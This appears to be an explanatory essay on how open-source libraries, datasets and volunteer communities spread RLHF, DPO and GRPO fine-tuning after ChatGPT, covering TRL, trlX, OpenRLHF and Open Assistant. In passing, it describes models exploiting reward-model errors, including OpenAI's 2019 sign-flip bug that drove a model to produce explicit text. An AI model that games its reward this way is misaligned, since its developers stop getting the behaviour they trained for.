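# How open libraries, tutorials and forums spread preference fine-tuning after 2022

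## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and what was public in December 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022. By then only a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, had trained large chat models this way. Within a few years, free software libraries, shared datasets, tutorials and online communities had made the method and its successors available to anyone who could rent a GPU, the type of processor on which neural networks run.

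RLHF needs a capable starting model, judgements from human labellers, working training code and a lot of practical experience. In December 2022, almost all of the theory was public, but only scattered pieces of these resources were.

### From base model to reward model

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. It continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model trained to act as an assistant, gave the name and the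 dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Practitioners call all training after the base stage post-training.

InstructGPT is the usual reference for the early form of post-training, and OpenAI reused its methods for ChatGPT with small changes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

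SFT trains the model to reproduce one given answer, token by token, without showing it which other answers would have been better or worse. Good example answers are also slow to write. So the contractors next ranked answers that the model had produced, between four and nine for each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contains from six pairs, for four answers, to 36 pairs, for nine. Pairs like these, with the better answer labelled, are called preference data.

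The preference data then trains a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number, the score r, for any prompt and answer. The link between scores and human choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labelled pairs. If the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 1.31, and the weights shift accordingly.

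A reward model trained this way measures human preferences only roughly. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test on separate groups of labellers, Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had trained them with 72% accuracy and those of other labellers with just under 70%. They also acknowledged that the scores reflected the preferences of a small group of mostly English-speaking contractors following OpenAI's instructions, not human values at large.

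### The objective and the KL penalty

In the last stage the model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is the model π's answer to it, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice, the trainer takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the same answer. If π is ten times as likely as π_ref to write an answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's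 score by 0.23.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what the labellers saw, and reinforcement learning favours any text that scores highly, even when the score is wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's early work on applying the method to text, already used both a learned reward and this penalty. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) later compared training with and without the penalty on a small scale, using a model that continued film reviews in a positive tone. Without the penalty, the reward rose easily, but the text became less natural.

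OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an accident that shows what the reward and the KL penalty each do. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained towards whatever the labellers liked least. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model went on writing natural English. Because the labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

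A large β keeps the model close to its starting point and limits how much it can improve, while a small β lets it exploit errors in the reward. The penalty also does not prevent every side effect. InstructGPT's scores on some standard language benchmarks fell during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues found that raising β reduced the reward considerably without fully restoring those scores, and that mixing in some of the original next-token training worked better.

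OpenAI did the reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm from 2017 that limits how far each update can move the model. Outsiders later spent much effort recovering the details of how OpenAI had used it. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT on the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work at a million billion operations a second) and reinforcement learning took 60, against 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Anyone who already had a strong base model could therefore add RLHF with a few per cent of the computing used to train the base model, but almost nobody outside the large laboratories had one.

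### LoRA

Memory was a separate obstacle. A PPO run of this type uses the model being trained, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and a network that estimates future reward. Adam, the usual optimiser, also stores two running averages for every weight it trains.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a method developed at Microsoft that reduces the number of weights to train. A language model consists largely of big matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

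A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size, holds 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers to train, one for every 256 in the original matrix. The optimiser's running averages shrink in the same proportion.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself, and their tests supported this. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 125-million-parameter model RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with LoRA, which trained only 0.3 million parameters, and 86.4 with full training. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved after each training run from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. These were all supervised tasks, so the experiments did not show whether the method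 would work with reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues released their code in 2021, well before interest in RLHF surged.

The remaining 350 gigabytes are the frozen weights, which still have to sit in memory. LoRA keeps the memory added by fine-tuning small relative to the base model, but it does not shrink the base model itself.

### The tools on offer in December 2022

Hugging Face's tutorial *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, published within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, is a good record of what was available to outsiders. Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and datasets and maintains widely used software for running them. Lambert and three co-authors explained the pipeline in plain language and then gave a short list of the available code and data.

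Public code for reinforcement learning from human feedback on language models began with *lm-human-preferences*, a repository OpenAI published in 2019 alongside its first experiments on text. The code could train a reward model and then fine-tune a language model against it. OpenAI also released its human labels, but not the software for collecting them. According to the README, the developers had tested the code only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, whereas the experiments had used a version with 774 million. They had run the training on eight data-centre GPUs with a specific early release of TensorFlow, a machine learning framework that most language-model researchers have since left for PyTorch. The repository is now archived, with a warning that the code may no longer work.

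Gwern, a writer outside OpenAI, tried to apply the code to folk tunes in a text notation between November 2019 and January 2020, and described the attempt in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. Runs on a single GPU always failed, although OpenAI had said they should work. The number of ratings had to be an exact multiple of the batch size, and Gwern had to enter it by hand in the source code. The worst problem was a rule, sensible for English prose, that gave a fixed score of −1 to any sample without a full stop near the start. Tunes in this notation rarely contain full stops, so every sample scored −1 and the model could learn nothing. OpenAI's paper mentioned the rule, but Gwern had missed it. After about 7,400 ratings, samples from the tuned model won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. Gwern guessed that there were too few ratings, which is plausible because OpenAI had needed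 60,000 for summarisation, though only 5,000 for simple changes of style.

By December 2022 three newer libraries, all in PyTorch, had grown out of this line of work. TRL used PPO to fine-tune models from Hugging Face's collection. trlX, an offshoot of TRL by the group CarperAI, handled models of up to about 33 billion parameters. RL4LMs came from Ramamurthy and colleagues, some of them at the Allen Institute for AI. They argued that a lack of open benchmarks and implementations was holding the field back and making researchers think reinforcement learning was too difficult for language tasks.

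RL4LMs let a user combine a model, a task, a reward and one of four algorithms. The reward could be a learned model of human preferences or an automatic measure, such as a sentiment classifier or the overlap between a summary and a reference text. The release also included a benchmark of seven tasks, among them summarisation, translation and small talk, and a new algorithm, NLPO, which stops the model from sampling unlikely tokens during training. In the accompanying experiments, a model with 220 million parameters, trained with a mixture of supervision and NLPO, outperformed a supervised model with 3 billion. This result supported the use of reinforcement learning, but the work was still some distance from a chat assistant, since the models were of the GPT-2 and T5 generation and the tasks had narrow definitions of success.

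### Data and the price of labels

Public preference data was scarcer than code. Hugging Face knew of one large dataset for a general-purpose model, from Anthropic, and a few smaller ones for single tasks such as summarisation.

Anthropic had collected its data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked to a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a second exercise they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which trained on the dataset, reports 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, ample for a reward model by the standards of the time. But roughly 20 prolific workers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data, so everyone who relied on this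 one public source was relying mostly on the preferences of a very small group. Anthropic vetted these workers mainly on the quality of their conversation, not on whether they agreed about which reply was better.

Hugging Face estimated in its tutorial that around 50,000 labelled comparisons were usually needed, which was probably more than academic labs could afford to collect. Hand-written example answers were even more expensive. The tutorial gave no prices, but Lambert later wrote that open groups in the period after ChatGPT could not meet data budgets of between $100,000 and $1 million. He was well placed to know, but he was also the tutorial's first author, so the two statements are not independent estimates. Costs of that order are believable, since labellers have to be recruited, trained and supervised.

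Preference data was expensive, and it also becomes outdated. Labellers judge a particular model's answers, and as that model improves, its answers become less like those the reward model has seen. OpenAI found in 2019 that summarisation models performed poorly when trained only on comparisons of the original GPT-2's output. A fixed public dataset of replies from Anthropic's models was therefore a useful starting point for outsiders, but a poor substitute for commissioning new labels.

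### What had been published and what had not

By December 2022, the core method of RLHF was public in enough detail for a competent graduate student to write it out. Anyone could read the reward-model loss, the full training objective, the sizes of the three InstructGPT datasets and how OpenAI chose its labellers. PPO had been public for five years.

Most people outside OpenAI could not run their own RLHF code on GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released the model's weights to the public. Microsoft's researchers had been able to train the model for their LoRA experiments, but ordinary outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's paid interface. OpenAI also kept the InstructGPT data to itself, which, as Ramamurthy and colleagues pointed out, made it impossible to compare a new method with OpenAI's on equal terms. No outside group had yet used the open libraries to reproduce a model like ChatGPT,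 and no one had published a complete recipe, meaning the data, code and settings needed to repeat a training run.

Skilled teams also relied on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that they used without writing it down. It is hard to document from outside, but the papers contain traces of it. OpenAI's staff settled labellers' doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the data, even though it was overfitting after one by the standard measure, because they had found that the extra passes led to better ratings. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters partly because training one of 175 billion could be unstable. Each of these choices takes up a single line in print but could have taken a newcomer weeks to work out. Other choices were unsettled even in the tutorial, which described the choice of starting model as unclear and the number of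 weights to freeze as an open research problem.

### The arrival of LLaMA and Llama 2

The lack of strong open weights was the first of these gaps to close. In February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, trained on publicly available text. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 26 gigabytes, compared with 350 for GPT-3. A model of that size fits on one data-centre GPU, and LoRA leaves enough room to train it there. The licence ruled out commercial use, but *From Words to Watts* (2023), a study of such models' energy use, counted LLaMA among the few state-of-the-art models that were publicly available.

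Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that permitted most commercial use. This time it released chat models as well as base models, so outsiders could download a strong assistant that had already gone through RLHF. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the process at length and reports that Meta collected over a million human comparisons, about twenty times the number that Hugging Face had thought too expensive for a university. Meta collected them in rounds, with new labels for each new version of the model, because the reward model's accuracy otherwise fell quickly. It did not release the comparisons.

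## TRL: from one developer's code to shared infrastructure

Once LLaMA had supplied the weights, outsiders still needed working training code. Most of them installed TRL, one of the three PyTorch libraries available in December 2022. Leandro von Werra began it as PPO code for language models. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) dates the first commit (saved change to the code) to before March 2020. Hugging Face now maintains the library with help from hundreds of contributors.

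Hugging Face announced version 1.0 of *TRL* on 31 March 2026, after more than 80 earlier numbered versions. By late August, the library's release list on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, showed seventeen releases in five months, the latest being 1.12.0. The first of these, von Werra's *trl 1.0.0* (2026), was still labelled "Pre-Alpha" in its package record, although Hugging Face had promised users a stable product in the announcement.

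Hugging Face published tutorials alongside the code, often within weeks of a new model or method. *TRL*'s documentation index lists one from 9 March 2023 on fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter model with RLHF on a 24-gigabyte consumer GPU. Others covered RLHF on LLaMA in April 2023 and DPO on Llama 2 that August, less than a month after Meta released Llama 2.

### What the library does during a run

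For a PPO run, the library loads the policy (the model in training), a frozen reference copy of it, the reward model and the value model, which estimates at each token how much reward the policy will receive. In each of thousands of cycles, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The library then compares each answer's reward with the value model's estimate, makes the tokens that did better than estimated more likely, and corrects the value model.

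TRL also has to fit all four models into memory. If each has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes apiece, the weights alone fill 56 gigabytes. Two of the models are trained, and for each of them Adam keeps two running averages per parameter, at four bytes each, which adds another 56 gigabytes. The total of 168 gigabytes is already more than two 80-gigabyte data-centre GPUs can hold. TRL therefore relies on other libraries such as DeepSpeed, whose ZeRO method gives each GPU only a slice of the weights and optimiser data and fetches the rest as needed. LoRA saves more memory because switching off the added weights gives back the original model, so the policy and the reference can share one set of frozen matrices.

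### What a short script leaves out

The DPO example on TRL's PyPI page has five statements. Two import code, one loads a public preference dataset, one specifies that dataset and a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the last starts training. With the command-line version, users don't need to program and only specify a model, a dataset and an output folder. In 2024, the instructions on the DPO page of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still included supplying a reference model with the same architecture as the policy and setting β. The trainer now supplies both, chooses the loss formula, learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, and converts conversations into tokens. Just a few years ago, Gwern was typing the number of ratings into OpenAI's source code by hand.

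Some of these defaults matter a great deal. For GRPO, a method that compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. The documentation cites several studies in which training worked without it, but that evidence comes largely from mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the final answer. The trainer also accepts a learned reward model, and a user who combines one with the default β loses the usual protection against a policy that exploits the reward model's errors. Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, an unofficial guide, gives a default limit of 256 tokens per answer, or roughly 200 words, which is shorter than many worked solutions in mathematics.

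TRL also cannot check whether a reward function rewards what the user intended. An early GRPO example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* had a reward function that was meant, according to its comment, to favour answers close to 20 characters long. The function returned the distance from 20 without a minus sign, so the answers furthest from that length scored highest. OpenAI made the same kind of sign error in 2019. A short script can also take a long time to run. Hugging Face's example for a model of half a billion parameters takes about a day on eight GPUs.

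Some of the know-how that used to stay inside skilled teams is moving into the software. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* matches published papers with the TRL trainers that implement them. The version 1.0 announcement also describes planned warnings for common failures. For example, if all the answers to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them, and TRL would advise the user to revise the reward function. Without such a warning, a beginner may miss a problem that an experienced practitioner would spot in the logs, and let the run continue for a day.

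### From PPO to DPO to GRPO

TRL's developers had to rebuild it as the favoured method changed. PPO keeps four models in memory, including a reward model and a value model. DPO trains directly on preference pairs, so it needs only the other two and generates no answers during training. Like PPO, GRPO generates answers during training, but it has no value model, and its reward is often a short program that checks an answer. With such a program and TRL's default settings, GRPO keeps only the policy in memory, plus any second copy of the weights used to generate answers faster.

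TRL gained new trainers quickly. Version 0.8.2, described in Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*, added two more preference methods, ORPO and CPO, and support for training models that read images. Version 0.9.3 added RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning method, and a second PPO trainer that, according to Hugging Face, followed OpenAI's implementation more closely. PPO still became less prominent in the library. An archived README in Ecosyste.ms' *TRL* listed SFT, PPO and DPO as the main techniques, whereas the current one lists SFT, GRPO and DPO. By June 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL* marked the PPO trainer as experimental, so the maintainers may change or remove it in any release without notice.

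This history explains why TRL's maintainers write each trainer out separately and accept the repetition. Large parts of the RLOO and GRPO trainers match almost line for line. Programmers normally put shared logic in one place, so DPO and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, might both inherit from a common "offline trainer". In Hugging Face's account, a shared structure fixes assumptions about what all methods have in common, and those assumptions have not lasted. Reward models were essential under PPO, optional under DPO, and then came back as programs that check answers, so a class designed around the original version would have become obsolete twice.

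The maintainers cite one of their own failures as evidence. They had created a general "judge" class to unify ways of evaluating answers, and Hugging Face promoted a new type of judge as a feature of version 0.13.0. Hardly anyone used the class, and it remains in the code mostly as a leftover. Duplication also has a drawback, since a bug in copied code must be fixed in every copy. The maintainers say this is manageable if they keep the copies closely aligned. The arrangement is convenient for someone who wants to change one method, because most of the algorithm is in one file and changing it does not break the other methods.

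### Users who never call TRL

Version 1.0 was mainly a promise to keep TRL stable for other software projects. Unsloth, which speeds up fine-tuning and reduces its memory use, and Axolotl, which runs training from a configuration file, had both built on TRL's trainers. Hugging Face says they have thousands of users. When TRL's developers renamed a setting or changed a default, those tools could break the same day. The maintainers now keep the interface of a stable core fixed between major versions and put new methods in an experimental section, where interfaces may change at any time. At launch the core was SFT, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO. By August the maintainers had added KTO and a trainer for distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's predictions.

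Other fine-tuning tools depend on TRL. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* explains GRPO settings using TRL's names for them. Oumi, another training framework, has a function that converts its users' settings into TRL's. LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning tool, runs its DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO training through TRL. Someone may therefore be running TRL's code without ever having opened its documentation, and will get TRL's defaults wherever the tool they use does not set its own.

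### How many people use it

According to Hugging Face's announcement of TRL 1.0, the library had 3.0 million downloads a month and implemented more than 75 post-training methods. The announcement compares TRL with eight other systems, including Torchtune, a fine-tuning library from the PyTorch project, and OpenRLHF and veRL, which are built for large reinforcement learning runs.

| Library | PyPI downloads a month | GitHub stars | Time since last release |
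|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | released that day |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | 11 months |
| veRL | 101,600 | 20,200 | 1 week |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | 3 months |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | 1 day |

LLaMA-Factory has almost four times as many GitHub stars as TRL but less than a hundredth of its PyPI downloads. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add and usually stays in place long after the person has moved on, so it measures past interest. A download is an installation, often an automated one. A server that reinstalls TRL to test each change to another program adds to the count every time, as can each new machine in a rented cluster. Installing a tool that depends on TRL also adds to it. PyPI's figures leave out researchers who copy the source code from GitHub to modify it, which probably lowers the counts for research-oriented projects such as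 OpenRLHF most.

Torchtune had gone 11 months without a release, yet it had a hundred times as many downloads as OpenRLHF, which had released a new version the day before. Torchtune probably did not have a hundred times as many active users, so download counts are a poor way to compare how widely the libraries were used.

The table's three million downloads therefore can't be converted into a number of users. They do support the weaker claim that far more automated systems and dependent tools install TRL than any of the rivals listed. Hugging Face compiled the comparison and says that TRL's full reach is hard to measure because most deployments are private. Some other rows, such as the one on how much infrastructure each system needs, are Hugging Face's own judgements of its competitors.

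The count of 75 methods probably includes many variants that a user selects by changing one setting. The August version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists 17 trainers, ten of them experimental, and the DPO trainer alone offers several loss formulas.

### Larger models and the time spent generating

TRL was slower to support people training very large models. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat was an early attempt to do so. It spread all four PPO models across the same GPUs with ZeRO and used a "hybrid engine" to switch between generating answers and training on them. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, argued that this arrangement becomes inefficient above about 70 billion parameters. They also criticised TRL for merging the policy and value models to save memory, which rules out OpenAI's recommendation to start the value model from the reward model's weights.

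OpenRLHF's developers were mainly concerned with the time spent generating answers, which took 80% of the running time when they profiled PPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A model writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the weights from memory again for every token. Answering many prompts at once lets each read serve the whole batch, but a large batch needs free memory, and four models sharing a GPU leave little. OpenRLHF puts the models on separate groups of GPUs and uses vLLM, a program designed for fast text generation, to generate the answers.

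Hu and colleagues then timed their system against DeepSpeed-Chat on Llama 2 models. The table shows how many seconds each system took to process 1,024 prompts, with 16 GPUs for the smaller model and 32 for the larger.

| Stage | OpenRLHF, 7B | DeepSpeed-Chat, 7B | OpenRLHF, 70B | DeepSpeed-Chat, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 263 | 590 | 2,253 | 3,473 |
| Synchronising weights | 4 | 66 | 112 | 1,158 |
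| Scoring | 33 | 74 | 323 | 2,013 |
| Training | 171 | 126 | 1,801 | 3,763 |
| Total | 471 | 855 | 4,489 | 10,407 |

OpenRLHF was 1.8 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat on the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.3 times as fast on the 70-billion-parameter one. The figures come from a competitor of DeepSpeed-Chat, although Hu and colleagues tuned it and fixed some of its bugs first. In the table, generation took less of DeepSpeed-Chat's time than their 80% figure, at 69% on the smaller model and only a third on the larger one, where scoring and moving weights took much of the time. Separate GPUs also have a drawback. On the smaller model, DeepSpeed-Chat finished the training stage sooner, probably because all 16 GPUs could work on it.

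Hu and colleagues used 80,000 prompts in their own PPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model. At the speeds in the table, OpenRLHF would process that many prompts in about ten hours on 16 GPUs with the small model and about four days on 32 GPUs with the large one. Free software had made RLHF at this scale possible for outsiders, but most of them still lacked the hardware.

VeRL went further, with tests on a model of 671 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's comparison. Giving each GPU its own share of the prompts is not enough at that size, so veRL can also assign different layers to different GPUs and split single matrices between them. Hugging Face rates its infrastructure burden as "very high" and lists no DPO trainer for it, so veRL suits a well-equipped reinforcement learning team better than a newcomer.

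TRL has since adopted part of this design. Its GRPO trainer can use vLLM, either on the training GPUs or on separate ones, and Hugging Face includes a script for a model of more than 70 billion parameters that uses four machines for training and a fifth for generation, each with eight GPUs. Because vLLM and the training code round numbers differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In effect, the policy learns from text generated by a slightly different model, which can destabilise training. Few newcomers would have known to correct for this, but TRL does so by default, weighting the update by the ratio of the two probabilities and capping extreme values.

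### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that developers would not need Nvidia hardware. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. Delangue has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

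The deal has not closed. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that US Justice Department officials are asking whether it would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt rivals. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree. Up to $1 billion of the price will go towards keeping Hugging Face's employees.

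Huang's announcement does not mention TRL. The library's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute the code, and a new owner cannot withdraw it from versions already released. A fork is realistic, since CarperAI had already made trlX from TRL. Upkeep is less secure because the frequent releases depend heavily on paid staff. Nvidia could move them to other work or have them tune the library for its own chips first, though the second would fit poorly with its promises. TRL's users also rely on Hugging Face's servers, since the standard example scripts download both the model and the dataset from them.

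## trlX and Open Assistant: volunteers try to build an open ChatGPT

A library such as TRL supplies only the training code. An open counterpart to ChatGPT also needed a base model, preference data and people willing to do the work. In 2022 and 2023, two online communities tried to bring these together. CarperAI wrote the code and looked for companies to provide the rest. Open Assistant, a project of the non-profit LAION, asked the public to write the data. Both recruited through Discord, a chat service where anyone can join a community's server and follow its discussions.

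### CarperAI and its fork of TRL

CarperAI grew out of EleutherAI, a Discord community whose members trained GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest freely available language model when they released it in February 2022. Louis Castricato had worked on preference learning there. According to EleutherAI's history of the period, he saw nobody building open models like InstructGPT, so he set up CarperAI in spring 2022 to build them. About eight months later the group had 13 full-time members and more than 40 volunteers. It soon joined Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

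In Interconnects' 2024 interview *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, Castricato told Nathan Lambert how trlX began. He and Alex Havrilla forked TRL, copying its code to develop it separately. Castricato considered TRL abandoned and buggy. They only wanted to add support for DeepSpeed and planned to contribute it to TRL, but ended up rewriting the library for companies and labs that already had engineers and large clusters.

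In October 2022, a week after releasing trlX, CarperAI announced that it would train an instruction-following model with RLHF and give it away. EleutherAI and the start-up Multi would train the model, Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect the human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the finished model. In TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models*, Will McKeon-White of the research firm Forrester called open-sourcing an effective way to find more testers, but said such projects need oversight and administration.

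The plan would have given outsiders most of what they lacked that December. The promised model does not seem to have appeared. Six months later, Stability AI released a different model, StableVicuna, built on Meta's weights, and called it the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF.

### What trlX could do

*trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) described a library for three kinds of user. People with one GPU got memory-saving features, and people with several GPUs in one machine could use DeepSpeed to train models of up to 20 billion parameters. For people with clusters of machines, trlX worked with two systems for very large models, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and Nvidia's NeMo, and the developers said it could handle models of 70 billion parameters or more.

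Much of the memory saving came from a design called Hydra, which freezes the policy's lower layers. Those layers stay identical in the policy and the reference model, so the two can share one copy, and only the top layers are duplicated. On a simple sentiment task, Havrilla and colleagues could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward a model reached. On larger models, freezing saved nearly half the memory. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, training 0.03% of the weights with LoRA cut memory use to a third.

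By combining Hydra, LoRA and DeepSpeed, the developers reduced the memory overhead of training GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by up to 75% with little loss of reward. A 75% reduction would let a job that needs four GPUs run on one. Training only eight layers also gave good results in their tests on summaries and dialogue, which are harder than sentiment.

There is less evidence that trlX could handle 70 billion parameters. Havrilla and colleagues evaluated answers only from models of up to 20 billion. For models of around 60 billion, they reported only speed, with half the parameters frozen. Castricato told Interconnects that PPO at 70 billion took about 100 GPUs, and that his team never found an efficient way to copy the updated weights into the separate program that generated answers. TrlX could probably run at that size, but few outsiders could have used it at that scale.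 It was also slightly slower than DeepSpeed-Chat on small models. With 6.7 billion parameters, trlX processed 0.41 samples per second per GPU, compared with 0.44 for DeepSpeed-Chat.

On dialogue, human judges preferred the PPO model to an SFT model of the same size at least 60% of the time, at every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. On summaries, the two largest PPO models won more than 70% of comparisons. Havrilla and colleagues found that SFT caused most of the drop in benchmark scores. The 20-billion-parameter base model scored 25.9% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and 4.1% after SFT. When they skipped SFT and applied PPO directly, the model scored 22.7%. Part of the drop may come from format, since a chatty answer can fail a test that requires an exact phrase.

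TrlX also included an alternative to PPO called ILQL, which learns from a fixed dataset. The developers gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, so they needed no reward model and generated no answers during training. ILQL came close to PPO with a fraction of the compute. DPO later became popular for much the same reasons, and Castricato thinks that if ILQL had come out a week after ChatGPT, it would have taken DPO's place. The library's README, CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, still lists only PPO and ILQL as algorithms.

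Havrilla and colleagues published some of the practical knowledge that OpenAI's papers had covered in single lines. They recommended batches of at least 128 samples, a learning rate about a tenth of the one for SFT, and dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread. They also stopped runs early, because long ones overfitted to the reward model. In the interview, Castricato called early stopping the main secret of PPO. He described starting 300 runs, killing 99% of them within a few steps and keeping the three that look promising. A newcomer with one rented GPU can copy the recommended settings but doesn't have the compute to start that many runs.

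### StableVicuna

Stability AI released StableVicuna on 28 April 2023. It was based on Vicuna, a version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA that the research group LMSYS had fine-tuned on conversations shared by ChatGPT users. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that this fine-tuning cost around $300.

Duy Phung, who worked at both Stability AI and CarperAI, trained Vicuna further in the same three stages as InstructGPT. According to Stability AI, the supervised fine-tuning data combined Open Assistant's conversations with 437,605 prompts and responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52,000 examples from another OpenAI model. Phung then used trlX to train a reward model on three preference datasets and to run PPO against it. Of the preferences, 348,718 came from Stanford's dataset, 160,800 from Anthropic's, and 7,213, or 1.4%, from Open Assistant's.

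StableVicuna was built on Meta's LLaMA weights, and most of its example answers came from OpenAI's models. The community's main contribution was the training code. Stability AI could not redistribute LLaMA, so it published only the difference between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's, and users had to apply to Meta for the original weights. The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce* reports that StableVicuna, like LLaMA, could not be used commercially.

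### How Open Assistant built and ranked its conversations

Open Assistant began in January 2023 and aimed to replace that borrowed data with human writing. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed. The dataset they released that April has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. These totals make it look somewhat more complete than it is. Of its 66,497 conversations, 52,159 are single prompts that nobody had yet answered, and 10,968 are complete.

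Volunteers built the conversations as trees. One wrote an opening prompt and three others checked it. More volunteers then played the assistant and wrote competing replies, and others followed each reply with a question. Under the paper's settings, a prompt received at most two replies and a tree was finished at about nine messages. Any path down from the opening prompt is a valid conversation, so one tree yields several training examples. The website handed out the work one message at a time, so a volunteer who left after ten minutes still contributed something usable.

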